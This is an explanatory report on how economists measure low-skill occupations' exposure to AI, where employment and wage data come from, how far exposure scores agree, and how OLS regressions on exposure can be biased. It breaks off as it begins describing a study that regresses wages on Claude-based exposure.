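# AI exposure, employment and hourly wages in low-skill occupations: what OLS regressions can and cannot show

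## Which jobs count as low-skill, and what does it mean that a job is exposed to AI?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been studying whether artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how many people work and what they earn. They can rarely observe how a given employer uses AI, so most of them score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do. They call this score AI exposure and check whether employment and pay have changed differently in high-scoring occupations. They usually use ordinary least squares (OLS) regression, which fits a straight line to the data, often with one data point per occupation.

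Much of this research concerns programmers, analysts and other professionals. But the largest occupations in the United States in May 2025 were home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million jobs, followed by retail salespersons and fast food and counter workers, with 3.9 million each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Researchers usually call such jobs low-skill, but they do not all define the term the same way.

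### O\*NET and its Job Zones

Most American studies take their descriptions of jobs from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers 923 occupations and lists the tasks, the working conditions and the preparation a newcomer needs for each. The O\*NET OnLine entry for customer service representatives, for example, lists thirteen tasks, including taking orders by telephone, keeping records of complaints, adjusting bills and comparing disputed merchandise with the invoice.

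O\*NET staff also sort occupations into Job Zones according to the education, experience and training they require. Until early 2026 there were five zones, from 1 (little or no preparation) to 5 (extensive preparation). *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) says that two trained analysts first read an occupation's task list, then look at survey answers about the schooling it requires from people who hold the job or know it as experts. Less than a high school diploma points to Zone 1, a diploma to Zone 2, a certificate or some college to Zone 3, a bachelor's degree to Zone 4 and anything beyond that to Zone 5. The analysts then consider experience and on-the-job training, which can move a job up a zone. They also compare the job with others on the same career ladder. For example, physical therapist aides are in Zone 2, physical therapist assistants in Zone 3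 and physical therapists in Zone 5. A senior analyst settles disagreements.

The zone is therefore a considered judgement rather than a measurement. It describes what the job requires for entry and does not measure the ability of the people who do the work. Analysts review only about a hundred occupations a year, so some zones rest on answers that are several years old.

In the older O\*NET definitions, Zone 1 included jobs such as dishwasher, barista and landscaping worker, and a person could become a waiter with no work experience. Zone 2 included orderlies, security guards, bank tellers and customer service representatives. The FLC Data Center, a wage site for employers who hire foreign workers, still uses the older Zone 2 wording.

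O\*NET has replaced this five-step scale with a four-level one, which entered its database in February 2026 with updated assignments for 325 occupations (O\*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition*, explain that automation and rising skill requirements had left few occupations in Zone 1, so O\*NET merged the two lowest zones. The new Zone 1-2 covers jobs that take between a few days and a year to learn and usually call for a high school diploma. Unless another rule is given, a low-skill occupation in this report is one in Zone 1 or 2 of the old scale or Zone 1-2 of the new one.

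The merger complicates research on AI. Dishwashers and bank tellers need similarly little preparation, but dishwashers mostly handle objects and tellers mostly handle information. Researchers using an older release can at least separate Zone 1 from Zone 2, but those using a current release have to find another way to split the group. Two studies of "Zones 1 and 2" that use different releases may not cover exactly the same jobs.

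### The same job under other rules

Other studies define low-skill work differently. Customer service representatives are a good test case because there are about 2.7 million of them and much of their work is talking and typing. The job is plainly low-skill in terms of the preparation it requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* profile lists the typical entry requirements as a high school diploma, no related experience and two to four weeks of training.

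Customer service representatives earn close to the middle of the pay range. Their median wage in May 2025 was $21.53 an hour, or $44,770 a year, about 12 percent below the median for all jobs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) sorts 750 occupations into fifths by median wage. The bottom fifth runs from about $24,000 to $30,000, and the middle fifth, where representatives' pay falls, from $38,000 to $49,000. Those cut-offs may come from an earlier year's wages, but they would have to rise by almost half to put representatives in the bottom fifth. A study that defines low-skill work as the worst-paid quarter of jobs therefore leaves out call centres, and with them a large share of low-preparation, language-based work.

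Pay also varies a good deal within the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a median hourly wage of $17.68 for representatives in business support services, the industry that includes contract call centres, and $23.41 for those in wholesale trade. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, these medians come to roughly $36,800 and $48,700. On the same cut-offs, the first is in the second-lowest fifth and the second is at the very top of the middle fifth.

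Some researchers sort workers instead of jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) computes separate figures for each education group within 451 occupations, so customer service representatives with and without a bachelor's degree can fall into different groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in one of the checks in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, single out occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree. A graduate who waits tables is grouped with other graduates under the first method but belongs to a low-education occupation under the second.

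Outside the United States, the usual standard is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which has four skill levels. Level 1 includes cleaners, kitchen helpers and labourers. Level 2 is very broad and includes clerks, shop assistants, machine operators and skilled trades. Customer service representatives are in level 2, but so are electricians, whom O\*NET places in Zone 3 because their apprenticeship takes several years. Defining low-skill work as level 1 therefore excludes call centre workers, but adding level 2 to include them also brings in electricians. Researchers can also apply ISCO groups to American data, as in a set of scores that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reproduces. For Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses a different scheme with four occupational skill groups.

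Low-skill jobs are most often confused with junior ones. Many headlines about AI and "entry-level" jobs are based on studies of young workers or junior posts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define their early-career group as workers aged 22 to 25. That group includes a 23-year-old software developer, whose job normally requires a bachelor's degree, but not a 45-year-old dishwasher, though hardly any job requires less education. The two categories overlap, for example in a 23-year-old call-centre agent, but a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

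### What an exposure score measures

Exposure rests on a simple picture of work, in which a job is a list of tasks. Someone reads each task on the O\*NET list and judges whether AI could do it or speed it up. That someone is often a language model, since O\*NET contains nearly 20,000 task statements. In its plainest form, the occupation's score is the share of tasks that pass:

exposure = tasks that AI could do or speed up ÷ all tasks in the occupation

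Suppose a rater decides that AI could do or speed up nine of a customer service representative's thirteen tasks. The job's exposure score is 9/13, or 0.69. If the same rater decides that AI could help with none of a dishwasher's tasks, that job scores 0. Published scores are more elaborate and differ in who rates the tasks, how they weight them and whether partial help counts.

The share of a job's tasks that are exposed to AI can differ from the share of working time spent on them. Reviewing the terms of an insurance policy is one of the representative's thirteen tasks, but only about 12 percent of representatives work for insurance carriers and related firms, and many of the others may never do it. By contrast, every representative in O\*NET's survey reported talking on the telephone daily. Unless the score is weighted by time or importance, both kinds of task count the same.

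The score also does not distinguish between automation and augmentation, either of which can raise it. Automation means that the AI does the task in the worker's place, as when a chatbot settles a billing complaint from start to finish. Augmentation means that the worker still does the task with the AI's help, as when software drafts a reply for the representative to correct and send. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in conversations with Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They classed 57 percent of the use as augmentation, which included learning and going back and forth over a draft, and 43 percent as automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same data but call augmentation "complementary usage" because growth economists already give "augmentation" a narrower technical meaning.

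Knowing whether AI automates or augments a job's tasks is not enough to tell whether employment will fall or rise. If help from AI lets each representative handle 20 percent more calls an hour and the number of calls stays the same, the employer needs about 17 percent fewer hours of work. If better or cheaper service brings in many more calls, the employer may need more hours. The effect depends on how strongly demand responds, which cannot be determined from a list of tasks.

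Exposure also differs from use, because a score describes what AI could do in a job even if the employer has no AI. Measures of observed usage are based on records or surveys of what people do with AI. Handa and colleagues matched a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task only if it came up in at least fifteen conversations from at least five accounts. By that test, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations.

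Such records also have limitations. A conversation about a task may not come from someone who does it for a living. A question about diet, for example, may come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. More important for low-skill work, Handa and colleagues left out all business customers. A company that runs its customer service through an AI system would normally use a business account, so the original data could not capture the use of AI that most worries call-centre workers. Later releases of the data do include traffic from companies' own software.

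### Where the figures on jobs and pay come from

For employment and wages, American researchers rely mainly on three sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) from a survey of employers. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. ADP, a private company that runs payrolls for other firms, gives some researchers access to anonymous records. The three sources measure pay somewhat differently, and the CPS has two measures of its own. One is the hourly wage that hourly workers report, which the BLS uses to count minimum-wage workers. The other is the usual earnings of all employees, which the BLS describes on its *Earnings (CPS)* page.

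| Pay measure | Tips | Commissions | Overtime | Whose pay is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS wage | included | included | excluded | the self-employed, household workers, most farm workers |
| CPS hourly wage | excluded | excluded | excluded | the self-employed, salaried workers |
| CPS usual earnings | included | included | included | the self-employed |
| ADP base pay, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it | excluded | excluded | excluded | part-time workers, anyone outside ADP's client firms |

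These differences are small for a software developer but can decide the result for a waiter. If customers start to tip less, the waiter's wage falls in the OEWS and in CPS usual earnings, while the CPS hourly wage and ADP base pay don't change. If a cleaner loses overtime, only CPS usual earnings fall. A self-employed house cleaner has no recorded wage in any of the three sources.

The CPS records age and education along with occupation, so researchers can apply almost any of the sorting rules above. But its wage sample is small. According to IPUMS CPS's *Outgoing Rotation Group/Earner Study User Notes*, interviewers ask about pay only in a household's fourth and eighth monthly interviews, which leaves about a quarter of the sample each month. That is about 15,000 households for 451 occupations, or 33 per occupation on average, including households in which nobody has a job. Average pay in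 a small occupation can jump from one quarter to the next because different people answered.

ADP's payroll records are large but cover low-skill work unevenly. The company pays more than 26 million American workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million of them every month up to June 2026. Their sample includes only full-time workers at firms that stay in the records throughout the period. Retail, hotels and restaurants are under-represented, and very few of the firms have fewer than ten employees, so a part-time cashier or a cook in a small family restaurant is unlikely to be included. Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers fill the gaps from the same worker's other records where they can. Pay is recorded as annual base pay rather than an hourly wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their employment results look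 similar when they add part-time and temporary workers. This helps with the exclusion of those workers, but the data still leave out employers who are not ADP clients.

The OEWS is by far the most detailed source by occupation, with employment and wages for some 830 occupations from about 1.1 million workplaces. It has no information on age or education, so researchers cannot use it to study junior workers or workers without degrees. A larger problem is that each release mixes older and newer answers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts only a sixth of the workplaces in each half-yearly round, or panel, and pools six panels. The May 2025 figures, published in May 2026, combine answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, to May 2025.

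Pooling delays and flattens any sudden change. Suppose that in the summer of 2024 employers cut the share of customer service representatives in their workforce by 12 percent, all at once. Only two of the six panels behind the May 2025 release came after the cut, so with equal weights the published share would be about 4 percent lower in that release, about 8 percent lower in May 2026, and the full 12 percent lower only in May 2027. The bureau adjusts total employment to a recent count of jobs, but it assumes that staffing patterns change slowly when it estimates the mix of occupations.

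The wage data have a similar weakness. Statisticians update older survey answers by assuming that pay in a detailed occupation moves like pay in a broader group of occupations. If AI held down wages only in call centres, the updated answers would still include the broader group's raises, and the gap in pay would look smaller than it was.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". Besides the pooling of survey panels, it lists a change of occupational codes between 2019 and 2021, a new estimation method in May 2021, new wage processing in May 2022 and poor response during the pandemic. Researchers use the series anyway because no other source has its occupational detail. The safest comparison is between releases three years apart, which have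 no panel in common. With the methods in place since May 2022, only one such pair exists so far, May 2022 and May 2025. The May 2022 release uses answers from November 2019 to May 2022, a period that includes the pandemic's closures and rehiring, so part of any change in kitchen, hotel or shop jobs between the two releases is likely to be recovery unrelated to AI.

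## How exposed are low-skill jobs, and do the measures agree?

These regressions take their outcomes from employment and wage data, but the exposure score must come from a separate source, and researchers now have at least ten scores to choose from. The choice hardly matters for dishwashers, because recent scores for that job tend to be low whatever the method, but it can matter a great deal for telemarketers and office clerks.

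### Scores from before ChatGPT

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compare six published scores with one of their own. For the oldest, from 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O\*NET ratings of things that machines did badly, such as persuasion, original thinking and finger dexterity. They then used the model to estimate, for each of 702 occupations, the probability that machines could take over the whole job. In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock asked crowd workers to rate 2,069 work activities on 23 questions about their suitability for machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the resulting occupation scores run only from 2.83 to 3.91.

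Michael Webb (2020) extracted pairs of a verb and its object from the titles of AI patents, so a title about recognising handwriting would yield "recognise" and "handwriting". He did the same with about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions, grouped similar nouns and measured how often each task's pairs appeared among the patents. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the frequent and important ones. Physical jobs score high, and wastewater treatment operators score highest. Steele and Cruz suspect this is because inventors can patent a robot or an instrument more easily than a new use for a chatbot.

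Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) chose ten applications, including reading comprehension, translation and image recognition, in which AI was improving quickly on standard tests (benchmarks). For each application, 200 people recruited online judged whether it could help with each of the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe jobs. The researchers averaged these ratings over the abilities a job requires, giving more weight to the important ones, and rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0. A job that consists of reading, talking and explaining therefore scores high. A 2023 version covers only language modelling.

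Most of these scores describe technology that could not hold a conversation, but they are still useful as a record of what researchers expected. Webb's patents include machines, and Frey and Osborne considered any kind of digital automation, whereas the newer scores consider only software. A low score for cashiers on a newer measure therefore does not account for self-checkout.

### Rating tasks against language models

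Most work on generative AI has replaced them with a score from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 followed the same instructions to rate 19,265 O\*NET tasks. They judged whether a large language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality.

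A task gets full credit if a chatbot alone can produce the saving, usually half credit if the saving depends on extra software around the model, and no credit if the saving isn't possible. Tasks that also require the model to interpret images get half credit.

exposure = (tasks a chatbot speeds up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

The customer service representative in the earlier example has nine exposed tasks out of thirteen. Suppose a chatbot alone is enough for two of them, and the other seven require software connected to the company's customer accounts. Counting those seven at half weight gives a score of (2 + 3.5) ÷ 13, or 0.42. The score falls to 0.15 if they count for nothing and rises to 0.69 if they count in full.

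The weight of one half is a convention, and exposure estimates depend heavily on it. GPT-4 put 41 percent of all tasks in the half-credit group and 13.5 percent in the full-credit group. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated how many American workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5. The number is 5.5 million if tasks that depend on extra software or images get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the question is how much an integration that nobody has built yet should count today. The weight matters particularly for clerical and call-centre jobs, since so much of that work happens inside a company's own systems.

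The ratings are also old. They reflect what GPT-4 judged possible in 2023, and economists were still using them in 2026. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi therefore had seven freely downloadable models rate the tasks again, assuming an AI system that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs but cannot access company databases. The models rated the tasks with and without recent news and research passages about each one. With the passages, they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the half-credit group.

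### Measuring use instead

Handa and colleagues measured use by having Claude sort conversations by task. Claude first screened out conversations unrelated to any occupation, then matched each of the rest to a single O\*NET task by working down a tree of 12 broad groups and 474 narrower ones. The researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the assigned task acceptable in 86 percent of them. When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the count.

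Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, also of Anthropic, turned later records into a measure of observed exposure, whose formula Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi set out. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the work-related data and also has a score of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. If it passes both tests, its score is:

task score = ½ + ½ × share of the use that is automated

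A task scores 0.5 if people only use Claude to help with it and 1 if they hand it over completely. Requests from companies' own software count as automated, so the measure can capture a customer service system that runs on Claude, but not one that runs on a competitor's model. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

Under the two tests, only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi could match score above zero, and Steele and Cruz calculate an average score of 0.08 across 872 occupations. The measure also depends on the 2023 ratings more than its name suggests. A kitchen task that Eloundou and colleagues rated zero scores zero even if many cooks ask Claude about it.

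In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built Microsoft's measure by identifying the work activities in 200,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot. They looked at how successfully and how broadly AI handled each activity, then linked the activities to the occupations that perform them.

Chat logs usually don't record the user's job, which is a serious problem for measuring AI use in low-skill work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified under one editing task, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A receptionist who tidies up an email with ChatGPT would probably be counted as an editor.

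Bick and colleagues surveyed workers online four times between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents saw the ten most important activities of their occupation and ticked those they perform, then those for which they regularly use generative AI. At the task level, the survey and the logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot agree poorly. The correlation between every pair is below 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

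### A score that moves with the technology

The capability scores above each describe a single moment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, scores each occupation at four stages instead: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and agents that carry out longer jobs with software tools. The paper dates the start of wide use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

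They first had a language model split each O\*NET task into three to six subtasks and estimate the share of the task's time that each one takes. This produced 99,157 subtasks. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about each subtask at each stage:

- How much of the time could AI save?
- Could AI finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person?
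- Does a person keep the advantage because the work requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement?

The researchers asked each model the first two questions twice, once about the technology alone and once taking economic, legal and organisational obstacles into account, and kept the more cautious answer. They put the results on a scale from 0 to 100, reversed the last one so that a higher number always means more exposure, and averaged them.

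exposure = (time saved + share AI can finish alone + 100 − share where people keep the advantage) ÷ 3

If AI could save 70 percent of the time on a task and finish 60 percent of it alone, and people kept the advantage on 20 percent, the task would score (70 + 60 + (100 − 20)) ÷ 3, or 70. The occupation's score weights each task by the share of workers who report doing it, so an insurance task that few customer service representatives perform counts for little. The researchers find that unweighted averages give nearly the same scores.

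Average exposure across occupations rises from about 12 points at the first stage to 27, 36 and 45 at the later ones. Dominski, Boes and Lee use the rise from the first stage to the last in their regressions. First-stage scores don't correlate with reported use of generative AI (−0.01), so including them would only add noise to the measure. Reported use correlates more strongly with the rise (0.71) than with the final level (0.57).

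### Exposure by preparation and pay

Exposure generally increases with the preparation a job requires, though not steadily. Eloundou and colleagues found only a weak rise across O\*NET's Job Zones. Steele and Cruz averaged five scores and found that exposure peaked among jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree, while low-paid jobs with low exposure clustered in Zones 1 to 3.

The usage data, which measure shares of Claude's traffic rather than exposure, show a similar pattern. In the December 2024 conversations that Handa and colleagues studied, Zone 1 accounted for 0.23 percent of use and Zone 2 for 9.4 percent, compared with baseline shares of occupations of 0.57 percent and 12.06 percent. Use was therefore 0.40 times the baseline in Zone 1 and 0.78 times in Zone 2. The ratio was 0.94 for Zone 3, 1.50 for Zone 4 and 0.58 for Zone 5.

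Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi give the fullest breakdown by pay. Their wage fifths, based on May 2021 pay, each contain about 26 million workers. The re-rated scores below are those the seven models produced using the news and research passages.

| Fifth of workers | Median wage of the occupation | Average score, Eloundou and colleagues | Average score, re-rated | Average score, re-rated and fitted to Claude use | Workers above 0.5, Eloundou and colleagues | Workers above 0.5, re-rated and fitted |
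|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid | $24,000–30,000 | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Second | $30,000–38,000 | 0.309 | 0.251 | 0.205 | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| Middle | $38,000–49,000 | 0.332 | 0.260 | 0.222 | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Fourth | $49,000–77,000 | 0.437 | 0.413 | 0.349 | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| Highest-paid | $77,000–202,000 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.418 | 34.2% | 38.4% |

The lowest-paid fifth has the lowest exposure on every version of the measure. Of its 25.4 million workers, about 1.2 million are in occupations above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings, and roughly 130,000 are in occupations above 0.5 on the fitted ratings. The share above 0.5 is much higher in the second fifth, which includes many clerical jobs. Customer service representatives probably belong in the second fifth too, since the cut-offs use 2021 wages.

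The fitted column needs some caution. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi weighted the seven models so that the combined rating would match recorded Claude use as closely as possible. Because 92 percent of tasks have no recorded use, the best match gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. Claude's users are also concentrated in knowledge work. The fit therefore lowers scores for jobs whose workers rarely use Claude, whether or not AI could help them, and the researchers recommend the unfitted version for measuring capability. Even that version relies on business and technology news, which covers office work much better than kitchen work.

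Exposure is also linked to higher pay outside the United States. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed exposure scores from several studies and found that they agree that high-wage occupations are more exposed. They report that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries.

### The split inside low-skill work

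Average exposure is low, but manual and clerical jobs differ sharply. Dominski, Boes and Lee list the ten occupations whose exposure rose most and the ten whose exposure rose least between the study's first and last stages. Six of the twenty are relevant here.

| Occupation | Rise in exposure (points) | Hourly wage (2019, in January 2020 dollars) | Workers with a bachelor's degree | Workers who report using generative AI |
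|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room attendants, bartender helpers and similar | 8.6 | $11 | 8% | 35% |
| Dishwashers | 9.0 | $11 | 5% | no figure |
| Helpers in construction trades | 11.1 | $17 | 7% | 15% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.4 | $12 | 8% | 11% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 57.9 | $14 | 35% | no figure |
| Miscellaneous office support workers | 58.5 | $22 | 42% | 44% |

The gap between the two groups is more than 45 points, while the average office occupation and the average computer occupation differ by about 12. Transcriptionists earn less than construction helpers and are among the most exposed workers in the economy.

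The two clerical rows are weaker examples of low-skill work than their pay suggests. Many transcriptionists train for a certificate first, which suggests Zone 3 under O\*NET's procedure. In the office support group, which includes desktop publishers, 42 percent of workers have a degree. Telephone operators and telemarketers are better examples of jobs with short training. They rank first and second on Eloundou and colleagues' separate rating of how fully a language model could automate each occupation. Dominski, Boes and Lee also cite 2025 work by Bharat Chandar that places customer service in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

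Workers in highly exposed occupations do not always use AI much. In surveys by Bick and colleagues, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, and use is among the lowest in personal service occupations. Clerical and administrative workers use it less than their exposure scores would predict. They suggest that some of these workers have modest technology skills and that others face rules on compliance or data privacy. For example, office support workers' exposure rose almost as much as programmers' did, but 44 percent of them report using AI, about the average across the occupations surveyed, compared with 81 percent of programmers.

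Dining room attendants show the opposite pattern, with 35 percent reporting that they use AI in a job with almost no rise in exposure. The sample may be very small, since the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and 35 percent of 20 is seven people. Or attendants may use AI for something that O\*NET does not list among their tasks. In either case, the survey is better for ranking broad groups of low-skill jobs than for describing a single one.

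An online survey could also miss cleaners and kitchen workers who seldom use a computer. Bick and colleagues weight their sample to match the occupations in the CPS, and they report that their figures for ChatGPT use agree closely with those from a survey of randomly drawn addresses that included people without internet access. This is reassuring about overall use, but it does not show that the cleaners who responded are typical.

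Reported use is also changing quickly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the same research, reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 percent. A regression that covers several years but uses one year's adoption rates treats early and late users as if they had started at the same time.

### How far the scores agree

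*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, calculates the correlations between five scores across occupations. One of the scores, by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, also uses a language model to rate O\*NET tasks.

| | Anthropic observed exposure | Felten | Eisfeldt | Eloundou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | 0.545 | | | |
| Eisfeldt | 0.626 | 0.776 | | |
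| Eloundou | 0.649 | 0.848 | 0.869 | |
| Tomlinson (Copilot) | 0.549 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.706 |

Scores that estimate what AI could do correlate strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.87. The two usage measures correlate less strongly with those scores and with each other (0.549). The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, is 76 percent for Eisfeldt and Eloundou but only 30 percent for Anthropic and Felten.

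The Anthropic figures cover 321 occupations, fewer than half of those for which Anthropic publishes a score. But Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi find almost the same correlation between the Anthropic and Eloundou scores (0.640) across 756 occupations, so the small sample does not seem to explain the disagreement.

These correlations probably overstate how well the scores agree on low-skill jobs. Across the whole economy, much of the agreement comes from easy cases, since almost any recent method rates programmers as more exposed than roofers. A study confined to low-skill jobs drops most of those cases. It keeps a large group of manual jobs, where recent scores agree because they are all low, and a smaller group of clerical, sales and telephone jobs, where the scores have more room to differ. Edlich and Slok put the five scores on a common scale and measured how far they spread around their average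 for each occupation. They find the same pattern in general, with a typical spread of 0.205 for occupations with low average exposure and 0.247 for those with high average exposure.

Exposure scores can also be checked against reported AI use. Bick and colleagues find that four widely used scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use across occupations. They also report that Lindenlaub and colleagues found a similarly moderate match in a 2024 survey of German workers. Dominski, Boes and Lee find that reported use has a correlation of 0.73 with the Eloundou score and 0.70 with the Felten score, about as high as with their own newer measure. Their measure is an improvement mainly because researchers can update it, and less because it predicts use better.

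### What the choice does to a study of low-skill jobs

Even the direction of the relationship with pay depends on the score. Steele and Cruz plotted six scores against occupations' 2022 median salaries. Exposure rises with salary on the four most recent scores, most steeply on Felten's. It is unrelated to salary on the 2018 machine-learning score and falls strongly with salary on Frey and Osborne's 2017 score. A cleaner or kitchen worker can therefore be in the "exposed" group under the 2017 score and in the comparison group under a 2023 one, even when the regression and wage data are the same.

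Recent scores avoid that reversal, but they leave very few low-paid jobs classed as exposed. In the 2023 ratings, fewer than one in twenty workers in the lowest-paid fifth are in an occupation scoring above 0.5. A regression limited to low-paid jobs would mostly compare a few clerical and telephone occupations with many manual ones, so anything else that affected offices and call centres could look like an effect of AI.

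A cut-off makes the problem worse. Edlich and Slok call an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on the Anthropic measure, and such occupations employ 5.8 million workers. Their 321 matched occupations average 0.171 on that measure, about twice the 0.08 that Steele and Cruz report for a much larger set, so the matching seems to have lost mainly low-exposure jobs. They have 239 yearly observations for service occupations between 2015 and 2025, or about 22 occupations if each appears every year. Only the service occupations that score at least 0.5 count as exposed. Edlich and Slok warn that their estimate for this group may depend on which occupations it includes.

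## What does an OLS regression on AI exposure estimate?

The simplest regression on exposure uses a plot with one dot per occupation, with the exposure score on the horizontal axis and the hourly wage on the vertical axis. OLS fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the dots to the line. Researchers mostly want the slope of that line, called the coefficient, which is the estimated difference in hourly wage associated with a one-unit difference in exposure.

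slope = sum of [(exposure − average exposure) × (wage − average wage)] ÷ sum of (exposure − average exposure)²

Take four low-skill occupations with invented scores and invented wages for 2022. Average exposure is 0.4 and the average wage is $16.50.

| Occupation | Exposure | Hourly wage | Exposure minus average | Wage minus average | Product | Exposure difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
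| Cleaners | 0.1 | $14 | −0.3 | −2.50 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Cashiers | 0.3 | $15 | −0.1 | −1.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Office clerks | 0.5 | $18 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Call-centre agents | 0.7 | $19 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | | | | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The slope is 1.80 ÷ 0.20, or $9 an hour per unit of exposure. A whole unit is the difference between a job with no exposed tasks and one in which every task is exposed, so the slope is easier to read as 90 cents an hour for each additional 0.1 of exposure. The line fits well here, with errors of 60 cents each for clerks and cashiers and 20 cents each for the other two occupations.

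Most studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, so the slope measures proportional differences. They often report it in log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the logarithm, and small changes in log points are close to percentage changes. In the example, 0.1 more exposure goes with a wage about 5.5 log points, or 5.6 percent, higher.

### Pay gaps that were there before AI

The wages in the example are from 2022, before almost anyone used generative AI at work. The technology can't explain why call-centre agents earned $5 more than cleaners, because the jobs already differed in other ways.

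The wage fifths in *Who Counts as Exposed?* are based on pay in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Average exposure is already more than twice as high in the fourth fifth as in the lowest on every version of the score. A regression of 2025 wages on exposure will therefore pick up this older gap along with any effect AI has had since.

Economists call the error omitted variable bias: something the researcher left out is related to both exposure and pay, and the coefficient on exposure absorbs its influence. Cunningham derives the size of the error in lecture slides on regression. Suppose that the wage depends on exposure and on the skill the job requires, and that skill itself rises with exposure:

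wage = constant + β × exposure + γ × skill

skill = constant + π × exposure + a remainder unrelated to exposure

Putting the second equation into the first gives the slope that a regression without skill will find:

coefficient found = true effect + effect of the omitted factor × slope of that factor on exposure

b = β + γ × π

Suppose that exposure has no effect on pay (β = 0), that an extra unit of skill adds $18 an hour, and that skill rises by 0.5 for each unit of exposure. The regression then gives a slope of 0 + 18 × 0.5 = $9, the same as in the example. Skill levels of 0.25, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.53 for the four occupations, with a base wage of $9.50, reproduce the invented wages to within 10 cents. If AI had instead cut wages by $4 per unit of exposure, the regression would still show a gain of $5.

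The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Some employers pay extra for dirty, dangerous or night work, which tends to have low AI exposure. Leaving out working conditions would then make exposed jobs look worse paid than they would if the regression controlled for those conditions.

In the example, controlling for skill reduces the coefficient on exposure to zero, but in practice researchers have to know which covariates to include and be able to measure them. Regressions on changes over time avoid part of the problem because they remove any pay gap that stays the same from year to year.

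### A wage regression on real data

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) ran a fuller regression of this kind in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They measured exposure as the share of Claude conversations that Anthropic matched to each occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that workers perform often. They converted the figures for 708 O\*NET occupations to 415 Census occupations, ranging from cleaners to software developers, and joined them to the 2024 CPS.

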